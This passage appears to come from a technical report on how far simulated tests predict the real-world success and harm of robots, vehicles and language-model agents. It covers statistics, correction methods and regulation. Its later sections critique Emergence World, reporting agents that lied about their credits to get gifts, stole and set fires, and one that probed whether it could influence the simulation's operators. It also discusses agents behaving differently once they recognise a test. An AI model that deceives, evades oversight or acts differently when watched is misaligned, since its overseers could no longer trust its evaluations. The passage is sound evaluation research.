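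Extra training on ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the simulator was worse at showing which changes hurt the policies most, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the small number of real tests. Five real runs on each of nine tasks give 45 runs per policy for each kind of change. With 45 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a perfect simulator would disagree with the real tests about the order of some policies with similar success rates.

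*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics engine with a video model trained to generate the next camera images from the robot's latest action. The policy reacts to these images, so the test is still closed-loop. A language model then grades the video. The team started the video model from photographs taken in RoboArena, a large real-world comparison of robot policies, and produced 4,186 runs with eight policies. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real scores. This is rapid progress, since in late 2025 Jain and colleagues found that an earlier video model ranked policies badly and often invented events when the robot touched objects.

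The grading explains part of the high correlation. The grader gives 0 to 5 points, with partial credit when the video model makes a mistake, such as making an object vanish as the robot grips it. With a plain success rate, the correlation was 0.901. Partial credit improves the ranking, but the score no longer measures how often something happens in the world. A safety test would have a similar problem, because a glass that vanishes from the video can't fall and break.

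Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting photographs to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the real RoboArena results, so the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed in the generated video. But the real results come from RoboArena's own settings, so the comparison can't show how the policies would perform in a real mine.

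### What a few agents can prove

A correlation calculated from a handful of agents is very uncertain. The standard method for a confidence interval, Fisher's transformation, converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3) for N agents. For r = 0.9 and eight agents, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The 95% interval for z is 0.60 to 2.35, and converting the ends back gives a correlation between 0.53 and 0.98.

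| Agents | 95% interval when the observed correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

With four agents, a correlation of 0.9 could come from a simulator that tends to rank worse agents higher. Jain and colleagues describe four policies, and their training settings list a fifth. If the comparison included all five, the confidence interval for the weakest scene, where the correlation was 0.81, would run from about −0.25 to 0.99. The high correlations in all six scenes strengthen the result, but less than six times as many policies would, because the same few policies appear in each scene.

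The RoboWorld result is stronger because a very high correlation has a narrower confidence interval. With eight policies and a correlation of 0.989, the interval is 0.94 to 0.998. For the plain success rate, it is again about 0.54 to 0.98.

These intervals treat the agents as random draws from a wider group. But many agents share a design or training data, and a developer's next agent may be better than all of them. The simulator may not distinguish good agents from excellent ones, even if it can distinguish poor agents from good ones.

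Running each agent more times makes its score more precise, but it can't replace testing more agents. Different versions of one agent can help if they behave differently, as when Kadian and colleagues changed the sensors and training conditions.

### Does the right ranking come with the right harm rate?

The correlations so far concern success or progress, but a safety claim needs a comparison of harm. Research on the sim-to-real gap often measures something other than harm. The mapping of 235 driving studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues groups measurements by whether they compare sensor data, the driving system's behavior, the vehicle's motion, or safety outcomes such as collisions. Although 94% of the studies report some procedure for measuring the gap or validating a way to reduce it, only 61 of the 235 (26%) use metrics from more than one group.

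A study that compares only camera images can show that a simulator looks more real. To show that this matters, it would also have to measure whether the car brakes differently or hits fewer pedestrians. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even using several families of measures doesn't by itself establish that the difference in the images *caused* the difference in the test result.

*MANIGUARD*, discussed earlier, does measure harm in both simulated and physical trials. Three policies each attempted two tasks: taking an object from a cluttered table without dropping or toppling anything, and opening a drawer without knocking over objects in its path. Each task had unchanged and altered scenes, giving twelve matched combinations of policy, task and scene type, each with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs.

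The correlation across the twelve cells was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success, and 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. For safe success, the simulator ranked the three policies correctly in all four combinations of task and scene.

The counts show what went wrong. Each entry gives the number of unsafe runs out of 30, first in simulation and then in reality:

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
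|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered table, unchanged | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Cluttered table, altered | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, unchanged | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, altered | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

On the cluttered table, none of the 180 simulated runs was unsafe, but 57 of the 180 real ones were. On the drawer task, the simulator overestimated the number of unsafe runs in some cases and underestimated it in others. Most of the differences where the simulator gave the higher count are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 19 for π0.5 is too large.

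Simulated and real rates of safe success can agree this closely even when violation rates don't agree at all, because safe success largely measures skill. A policy that rarely completes the task can't often complete it safely, so the weakest policy ranks last both in simulation and in reality, even if the simulator misses every accident. A high correlation for safe success therefore doesn't show that the simulator predicts how often policies cause harm.

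#### Zero unsafe runs in 30

If 30 independent runs produce no unsafe events, the zero-failure bound puts the unsafe rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence. On the altered table, π0.5 was unsafe in 17 of 30 real runs, or 57%. If the true real rate had been 9.5%, the chance of 17 or more unsafe runs would be less than one in a billion. The bound missed the real rate because it applied only to the simulator, not because of bad luck.

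Running more simulated episodes would not have helped. In the main *MANIGUARD* benchmark, four policies trained on its demonstrations made 3,300 simulated runs on 55 cluttered-table tasks without a violation. If those runs are treated as independent, the simulated violation rate is below 0.1%. The rate for real robots on the altered table was several hundred times higher.

The simulator's physics may explain only part of the difference between the simulated and real results. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. A person judged the real runs, while a program judged the simulated ones using exact positions and contacts, so the standards may have differed. A better design would have the same person judge videos of both simulated and real runs without knowing which policy was in control. It would also run the program on the real scenes, using sensors to track the objects.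 If the results still differed, the cause would more likely be the physics or the policy's behaviour.

The physical trials also covered only one basic scene per task, which the operators rearranged or recoloured for the altered runs. The trials are good evidence that this simulator can miss a large amount of harm, but not of how much it misses on other tables.

#### When both sides show zero

When harm is rare, a comparison with few runs can detect only very large errors in the simulator's predicted rate. In the unchanged cluttered scene, π0.5 had no unsafe outcomes in 30 simulated runs or 30 real ones. Those results are compatible with an unsafe rate of 0.01% in simulation and 9% in reality.

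Suppose a simulator gives a harm rate of 0.1% and the real rate is 1%, the same factor of ten as for simulator X. A tester who did 30 real runs would see no harm 74% of the time, and so would have no reason to doubt the simulator. With 300 real runs, the tester could reject the simulated rate if two or more runs caused harm. That would happen about 80% of the time if the real rate were 1%, and only about 4% of the time if the simulator were right. If the simulated rate were 0.01% and the real rate 0.1%, the same check would take about 3,000 real runs. Statistical methods that combine simulated and real data can reduce the number somewhat, but they also need real runs.

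The tester should spend some of these real runs on altered scenes. In the unchanged cluttered scene, the simulator's predictions were right for two of the three policies and missed four unsafe runs out of 90. After the changes, they missed 53 out of 90. A tester who had checked the simulator only on the unchanged scene would have wrongly trusted it on the altered ones.

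## Estimating real-world risk from simulated and real runs together

A developer may have 10,000 simulated runs and only 100 real ones. The simulated runs give a precise estimate of the risk that may be wrong, and the real runs give one that is right on average but imprecise. If the developer runs some situations both ways, the difference between the results shows how far off the simulator is, and the developer can use it to correct the results of the other simulated runs.

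### Adding a correction to the simulated rate

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few trustworthy measurements with many predictions that are easier to get. Astronomers, for example, can classify a small number of galaxies by eye and let a vision model classify the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots by treating each simulated run as a prediction of a real one.

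The tester draws situations at random from the population that the claim covers and builds a simulated copy of each. The robot runs in every copy, but it faces only n of the situations in reality, again chosen at random. If Y is the real result and f is the simulated result in the same situation, the estimate of the real rate is

(average of f over the N simulated-only situations) + (average of Y − f over the n matched situations)

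The second average is the correction. If the simulator is too lenient by five percentage points, the correction will be about five points. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it less precise:

variance of the estimate = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term of the variance. Real runs alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps only if the difference Y − f varies less than Y does.

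Suppose a delivery robot faces 100 situations both ways, with these results:

| | Collides in reality | Does not collide in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Collides in simulation** | 8 | 2 |
| **Does not collide in simulation** | 7 | 83 |

The robot collided in 15% of the real runs and 10% of the matching simulated ones, so the correction is +5 percentage points. It collided in 9% of another 10,000 simulated situations, so the estimated real-world collision rate is 14%. The difference Y − f was +1 seven times, −1 twice and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875.

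| Method | Estimated collision rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs only | 9% | 0.3 points |
| Real runs only | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Simulated runs plus correction | 14% | 3.0 points |

The combined estimate is about as precise as an estimate from 144 real runs alone. Unlimited simulation would raise that number only to 146, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 matched pairs.

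When failures are uncommon, the correction helps only if more than about half of the simulated failures also happen in reality. Here, eight out of ten did. In the earlier example, where a robot failed in ten of 100 scenes in simulation and ten in reality, only four of the ten simulated failures were real. The variance of Y − f was 0.12 there, compared with 0.09 for the real results alone, so the correction would have made the estimate less precise.

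### SureSim: 60 real objects instead of about 80

Badithela and colleagues used their version of the method, SureSim, to test how well a robot arm picks up and places objects it was not trained on. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They then matched the simulated robot, cameras, table texture and background to the real ones.

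One real run and one simulated run from the same starting point often end differently by chance. To reduce this noise, the researchers used the same random seed for both runs. They also ran the simulated robot from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square around each real starting position and averaged the results. For the simulated-only runs, they took more than 2,100 objects from an existing library and removed types, such as plates, that had no counterpart among the real objects.

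The scores gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals with a betting method similar in principle to the sequential test described earlier. These intervals are valid for any number of runs, as long as the scores have known limits. In each analysis, they drew 60 matched cases at random from their data and repeated this 100 times.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real testing saved |
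|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, average of five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, one of four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, one of the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

A saving of 25% means that 60 real objects gave an interval as narrow as about 80 would have given without simulation. For the first policy, the interval's average width fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. With π0, extra simulation stopped helping after a few hundred runs, as the variance formula predicts.

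The last two rows use the same policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder both in simulation and in reality, and removing it eliminated the correlation. The simulator could apparently predict that one position was harder, but not which objects would cause trouble from the easier positions. A tester who already knew about the hard position could probably have gained much of the same precision without a simulator, by running a fixed share of the real tests from each position.

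### Scaling the correction with control variates

The simple correction gives the simulator full weight even when it predicts poorly. The method of *control variates* multiplies the simulated results by a number β first:

estimate = average of (Y − βf) over the matched situations + β × average of f over the simulated-only ones

If β is 1, this is the previous formula, and if β is 0, it ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value, which is β = N/(N + n) × Cov(f, Y)/Var(f). With that value,

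variance of the estimate = Var(Y)/n × (1 − N/(N + n) × ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across situations. This differs from the sim-vs-real correlation discussed earlier, which has one data point per agent. A simulator can rank agents well and still be poor at predicting which situations will defeat any one of them.

In the delivery example, ρ is 0.61 and the best β is about 0.72. The estimate becomes 14.3% with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is as precise as an estimate from 157 real runs alone. For the robot with six false alarms out of ten, ρ is 0.33, and 100 real runs plus unlimited simulated runs give about the same precision as 112 real runs alone. This gain is small, but the simple correction made the estimate worse.

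With unlimited simulation, n real runs are worth n/(1 − ρ²):

| Correlation ρ | What 100 real runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

Simulation therefore saves a great deal of real testing only when the correlation is very high.

#### Results on driving and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues first tried the method with two kinds of simulation in nuPlan, a driving dataset and simulator. They used open-loop runs, which take less compute and have other road users follow fixed paths, to improve estimates from closed-loop runs, in which other road users react. Four open-loop measures together had a squared correlation of 0.568 with the overall closed-loop driving score at intersections. With unlimited open-loop runs, 100 closed-loop runs would give as precise an estimate as 100/(1 − 0.568), or about 230, closed-loop runs alone. With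 565 matched pairs of runs and 1,320 extra open-loop runs, as in the paper's main intersection test, every 100 closed-loop runs would be equivalent to about 166. Both kinds of run are simulated, so these figures don't show how much real driving the method could save.

The correlation was lower for a measure more closely related to danger, which was whether the car came within one second of a collision. The correlation was about 0.43 at intersections, so 100 closed-loop runs would be worth at most 123.

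The same paper also uses recordings of an automated car in 138 intersection events and 75 events on curved roads. For each event, a simulator reconstructed the scene, replayed the first two seconds and then let the driving system control the car for eight seconds. The researchers added 781 simulated intersection events and 423 on curves. The correlations were above 0.9. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the variance of the estimate fell by 83% at intersections and 70% on curves. Matching the intersection result without simulation would have taken 807 real events instead of 138.

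This large saving applies to the average distance to the nearest vehicle, not to the collision rate. A car can't drift far from its recorded position in eight seconds, so the simulated distance is likely to be close to the real one when the drive is uneventful. The simulator might still be wrong about the few near-collisions, and those errors would hardly affect a correlation across 138 events.

The method gained almost nothing on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 matched runs, and the correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07. They then trained a small neural network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. With that correlation, 145 matched runs would give an estimate as precise as 200 real runs alone. But training the network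 also took 50 real runs, so the total is 195 real runs instead of 200.

Luo and colleagues found that a similar network for nuPlan could be trained on other types of traffic situation, so all the matched runs can be used for the estimate. This is worth trying when old test data exist, although the network may not work as well in a new setting.

#### Intervals that are too narrow

The variance formula assumes that the tester knows β and ρ, but the tester has to estimate them from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested the effect of this estimation by treating one simulator setting as "real" and another as "simulated", which let them measure the true average with many more runs. The control-variate intervals missed the true average more often as the number of simulated runs grew. SureSim's intervals are wider but keep their stated confidence, so they are the better choice for a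 safety claim based on a few dozen real runs.

### Where the correction can go wrong

The correction makes up for the simulator's errors, but not for a poor choice of situations. Suppose the delivery robot works on dry pavements 80% of the time and wet ones 20% of the time. The simulator underestimates its collision rate by one percentage point on dry pavements and 21 points on wet ones, so the average error is five points. If the testers do their real runs only on dry days, they will add one point to the simulated rate of 9% and report 10% instead of 14%.

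Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real driving data often over-represent interesting or dangerous events. Testers can correct for this with importance-sampling weights if they know how much more likely they were to select each kind of event, but they usually can't correct for it if they selected events by judgement.

The tester has to draw the simulated-only situations from the same population as the matched ones and build them the same way. If a new batch of simulated scenes contains harder obstacles and has a collision rate of 12% instead of 9%, the estimate rises to 17% even though the robot and the world are unchanged. SureSim's experiments could have this problem because the matched objects came from photographs and most of the extra ones came from a library. Badithela and colleagues say a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models would be better, but none exists yet.

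Poor matching within pairs is less serious. If the simulated table is slightly too slippery in every scene, whether or not the scene is paired with a real run, the correction accounts for this. If the simulated cup stands ten centimetres from where the real one stood, the two results agree less often and the interval gets wider. In both cases the estimate stays right on average.

A correction also applies to only one version of an agent, so testers need new real runs after retraining. In Kadian and colleagues' navigation test, for example, an agent that had not learned to slide along simulated walls would have needed a much smaller correction.

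#### When no harm appears in the real runs

If harm is rare, 100 matched pairs may contain no harm in either reality or simulation. Every difference is then zero, so the correction and its calculated standard error are also zero. The formulas would give the simulated rate with a very narrow interval that understates the uncertainty, just as a calculated standard error of zero does after 300 episodes without a collision.

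The real harm rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus the share of situations in which harm happens only in reality. If 100 randomly chosen pairs of simulated and real runs contain no such case, the zero-failure bound puts that share below about 3%. But 100 real runs without harm would give the same 3% limit on the real harm rate without a simulator, so simulation doesn't reduce the number of harm-free real runs the tester needs.

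The correction would have been zero for π0.5 in *MANIGUARD*'s unchanged cluttered scene, yet more than half of the real runs were unsafe once the operators altered the scene. Importance sampling can concentrate real runs on scenes like the altered one, but it helps only if the tester correctly guesses where the simulator misses harm.

### Real runs at one site

A company might simulate 50 warehouses but do all its real runs in the one nearest its office. It can then see how the simulated collision rate varies between warehouses, but not how the simulator's error varies, because it has measured that error in only one place. The error might be large in a warehouse with a polished floor and small in one with a rough floor.

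This is the problem of between-map variance again, now applied to the correction. With m matched runs at each of S randomly chosen sites,

variance of the correction = B/S + W/(Sm)

where B is the variance of the simulator's error between sites and W is the variance of Y − f within a site. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of four percentage points between sites, and W is 0.0875 as in the delivery example:

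| Matched real runs | True standard error of the correction |
|---|---|
| 100 at one site | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 at one site | 4.1 points |
| 10 at each of ten sites | 3.2 points |
| 100 at each of ten sites | 1.6 points |

One hundred runs spread over ten sites are more informative than 1,000 runs at one site. The company would not notice the problem from its own data, because the usual calculation for 1,000 runs at one site gives a standard error of only 0.9 points. SureSim's real trials varied the objects and starting positions in one robot set-up, so its intervals apply to new objects in that set-up but not to a second laboratory.

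### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

Regulators of automated vehicles accept simulation as part of the evidence, but first they require manufacturers to show that it is credible. In the European Union, the rules are in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the assessment looks at five properties of a simulation:

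- capability: what it can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

The manufacturer has to compare the simulation with reality on suitable measures, such as detection rates, speeds over time or the moment when braking begins. It also has to justify the difference it tolerates, find out which settings affect the results most, and estimate the uncertainty that comes from the inputs, the settings and the design of the model. If that uncertainty is large, it must add a safety margin. If a simulation involves randomness, the manufacturer must measure the variance and be able to rerun the simulation exactly.

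All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority reviews. The authority may also carry out physical tests. The result defines the range of uses for which the simulation counts as evidence.

The credibility rules set no minimum correlation, number of real runs or number of sites. The manufacturer proposes the threshold and the authority judges it. But the rules require the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulation to perform "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". A manufacturer could support this by comparing simulation with reality at sites it did not use to tune the simulator.

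The correction described above could also help to set the safety margin. In the delivery example, the simulated rate was five points too low on average, with a standard error of three. The one-sided 95% upper limit on this error is about ten points, so a manufacturer relying on the simulated rate of 9% would have to allow for a real rate of up to about 19%. The regulation requires a margin but doesn't prescribe a formula for it.

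*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 without changing the part on simulation credibility. It made it possible to approve cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. Other driverless uses remain limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

#### The UN method and its status in late 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) developed guidelines called the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a version updated in June 2023. The method combines simulation with track tests, real-world tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles on the road. The safety claim therefore doesn't have to rest on a single kind of test, and monitoring can reveal errors that the earlier tests missed.

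In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum wrote this approach into two parallel sets of rules. Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A late amendment proposal added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

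The two sets of rules differ in legal status. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The members established the regulation by consensus vote on 24 June 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It takes effect through each country's own rules.

The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The official notification, dated 30 July 2026, gives members six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month of the June vote. In early December 2026 it was still a draft, provisionally numbered 185.

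## Judging studies of language-model agents in one simulated world

Studies of language-model agents sometimes simulate something that has no real counterpart, such as a town inhabited only by AI agents, so the simulation can't be compared with the real thing as a car maker's simulator can be compared with a road. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind that drew a lot of press coverage. It shows how the earlier questions about maps, repeats and conditions apply to such agents.

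### Five towns

The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Its ten agents act through more than 120 software tools. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which an agent can earn by pitching its achievements to the others, receive as a gift or steal. Agents can also propose laws, punch each other and set fire to buildings. The instructions describe violence, theft and arson as criminal, but the software allows them.

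Akkil and colleagues ran five towns for up to 15 days each, with the same map, roles, rules and starting credits. In four towns, a single model controlled all ten agents. In the fifth, mixed town, Claude controlled two agents, GPT-5-mini two, Grok three and Gemini three. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's web page *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
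|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The town with no crimes had the most deceptions. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers found such cases by having another language model search all 70,489 logged actions, then checking each suspicious one against the town's records. They excluded another 11 false statements in the Claude town because the agents had declared them part of an experiment.

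The count of 18 deceptions overstates the number of separate decisions to deceive, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times. All 29 flagged statements in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The search may also have missed subtler lies, because it covered at most 300 characters of detail for each action.

The crime totals depend on how long the agents lived. Gemini's 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's 183 in about four days both come to roughly 46 a day. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect growing restraint. But Emergence AI notes that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

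Some of the counts are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown for the mixed town adds up to 237 violations, not 352, and neither source explains the difference. A table in the paper lists 28 fires set by one agent, Flora, but the text gives 56.

### One town is one observation

On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who immediately punched back. Little more than an hour later, a third agent stole Anchor's credits, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. In the Claude town, the agents spent their first day passing laws. Each agent's conduct depended on what the others had just done, so the ten agents in a town can't count as ten independent tests of a model. The unit of analysis is therefore the town, and the paper reports one town per condition. Medical statisticians reject the equivalent design, a trial with only one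 cluster in each arm.

The researchers ran each configuration several times and report one "representative" run for each. They say the numbers varied but the overall behaviour was consistent. Repeating the runs makes it less likely that the results are flukes, but how much less depends on the number of repeats. Suppose three Claude towns survived and three Grok towns collapsed. If the model made no difference, all three collapsed towns would be Grok towns one time in 20. With five towns for each model, and all five Grok towns collapsing, it would be one time in 252. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or their individual results.

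Whether runs count as "consistent" also depends on labels that the researchers applied loosely, so two runs could share a label and still differ a great deal. They called the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which they define as having an intact population, although all ten agents died. Their definition of "collapse", in which fewer than half the agents are still operating, fits both that town and the mixed one.

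A full comparison could take fewer than ten towns per model. Suppose one model's towns average 600 crimes and another's 300, with a standard deviation of 200 between towns of the same model. The formula for training seeds, applied to towns instead of trained agents, gives 2 × 7.84 × 200²/300², or about seven towns per model. Using a t-test raises this to about eight.

#### One set of instructions

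More runs of the same town would still test only one design. The agents' instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore "influence", one of an agent's needs, and then describe violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool limits its use to when "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One role includes the instruction to "take what you can". A model that interprets these lines as directions for playing a character may commit many crimes in this town and few in a town with plainer instructions.

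Akkil and colleagues write that a high crime count under identical rules shows that the tendency comes from the model, not the environment. Because every town had the same rules, differences in the rules can't explain the differences in crime. But the results can't show whether a model would also commit more crimes under other rules, because the wording of these rules may affect some models more than others.

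The models were also cheaper versions, not each company's best, and Grok ran in a mode without extended reasoning.

#### The headlines

The paper's limitations section is more careful, making "no statistical claims about model rankings". Some press coverage was not. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, says in its headline that "Claude was the safest", and reports the Claude town's zero crimes but not its deceptions. The headline of Riethmüller's *Research simulation* is about how different models "would rule the world". Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* at least raises the question of whether the agents would do the same in the real world.

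Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes and Gemini 3 Flash committed 683. That gap is very large, and the repeat runs reportedly had similar outcomes, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably does commit fewer crimes than Gemini 3 Flash in this town under these instructions. Before calling it the safest model, researchers would have to decide how much the deceptions matter and then test the models in other towns.

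### Do an agent's neighbours change its conduct?

Akkil and colleagues also claim that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. They compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one:

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

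#### Three violations by one Claude agent

The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. All three were the work of one agent, Kade, on Day 10, after Flora had burned down its home. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. (The threat doesn't fit the paper's own counting rule, which covers only punches, thefts and arson.)

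Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. At its mixed-town rate of three violations in 4,122 actions, it would have been expected to commit 1.3 there, with about a 26% chance of committing none. The three violations were also part of a single episode. If all ten agents in the all-Claude town acted as often as Kade, a rate of one episode per 8,168 actions would give an 11% chance of no episodes there. The change from zero to three violations is therefore weak evidence that Claude agents became more likely to break rules.

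It is also unclear whether Kade learned unsafe norms from its peers, as Emergence AI suggests a safe agent can, or was disposed all along to retaliate against anyone who burned its home. Such a disposition would not have shown in the Claude town, where nobody burned its home. Retaliation fits Kade's behavior better, since it acted on one day and against one agent.

Under either explanation, the episode matters to someone deploying these agents. It shows that a Claude agent with a clean record among peaceful neighbours can steal when provoked, though not how often that would happen.

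#### Grok's tenfold drop

Grok changed the most, which is the most suggestive result in the comparison. The researchers say a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town restrained it, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". By their count, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the other eight agents committed the remaining 21.

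Roles may explain part of the drop. Grok controlled three roles in the mixed town and all ten in its own, so a fair comparison would cover only those three roles in both towns. Conduct also varied between agents running the same model in the same town. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for Flora. The difference could come from their roles, what happened to them or chance. Each role in the mixed town had only one model, so its results can't separate these explanations or distinguish the effect of role from that of model.

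These replications would settle the main questions:

| Question | Replication |
|---|---|
| Do the models differ in this town? | Run at least eight towns per model and report them all |
| Do the differences hold elsewhere? | Repeat this with other maps, instructions and roles |
| Do neighbours change an agent's conduct? | Keep one Claude agent in the same role and randomly choose the model that runs its nine neighbours, over many towns |
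| Does the agent retaliate or learn new norms? | Burn its home in a peaceful town, and compare this with a violent town in which nobody harms it |
| Does the role or the model matter more? | Rotate the models through the roles |

The platform can already stage a rogue agent or a sudden disaster, so the fourth experiment would need little new software.

### Ten runs in one market

*Business Arena*, from August 2026, handles repetition much better. A language model runs an online shop for 30 simulated days, starting with $80,000. It buys stock, sets prices, applies for permits and competes with 60 scripted sellers. Each of 15 models played ten separate episodes in the same market. No two models traded against each other, so each model's ten episodes count as ten observations, whereas the ten copies of a model in Emergence World produced a single town and count as one.

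The intraclass correlation for a single episode was 0.626, meaning that about 63% of the variance in final wealth lay between models and the rest between repeated runs. Averaging k runs raises the reliability to

k × 0.626 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.626)

This gives 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. The researchers also checked the ranking directly by splitting each model's ten runs at random into two groups of five and ranking the models separately in each group. They repeated this 50,000 times. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models came top in 98.7% of the splits.

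Reliability can be high across 15 very different models while some places in the ranking remain uncertain. Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about $20,000 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the standard error of that difference is about $26,000.

The reliability figure of 0.944 applies only to final wealth and does not cover trading without a permit, the study's most safety-related measure. MiniMax M2.5 averaged about 23 such violations per episode, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised ones.

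#### What repetition leaves out

All 150 episodes used one market seed, and the researchers claim reliability only for that market. Like a driving map, a market may suit some models better than others, and repeating the test in the same market would not reveal this.

If a third of the apparent difference between models came from how well this market happens to suit each model, the correlation between ten-run averages in two different markets would be about 0.63, not 0.944. Even with unlimited runs in each market, it could not exceed 0.67.

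The study contains some evidence that results depend on the market used. The researchers tested scripted strategies in ten markets, and one that responded to unexpected incidents earned more on average than one that ignored them. It won in eight markets but not in the other two. A tester who used only one of those two would not have seen the advantage, however many times they repeated the test. Running the 15 models in several markets would show how often their ranking changes.

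### When an agent recognises the test

A problem particular to language-model agents is that they can detect signs of being tested and behave differently because of them. Even many runs in many worlds do not solve this. Simulation and reality then differ partly in how the agent behaves, and better physics or more realistic prices would not remove that difference.

The agents in Emergence World had no reason to think their town was real, since their instructions name it and describe it as "an agent civilization". According to Emergence AI, Mira began testing whether its billboard posts could influence the people running the simulation. A model that would never set fire to a real building might do so if it thinks it is in a game, and a model might also behave better when it thinks people are watching.

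Suppose a model takes its situation for a test in a share t of episodes. If its harm rate is h₁ when it does and h₂ when it doesn't, then

overall harm rate = t × h₁ + (1 − t) × h₂

If t is higher in testing than in deployment, the test gives the wrong overall rate even if the simulation is otherwise perfect. Running more episodes doesn't help, because they are tests too. *RT-SAFE* could measure the effect of pausing the world by switching the pause off, but researchers can't run a test that isn't a test. They can only vary the signs that it is one, or what they tell the model.

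#### Sorting runs by what the model said

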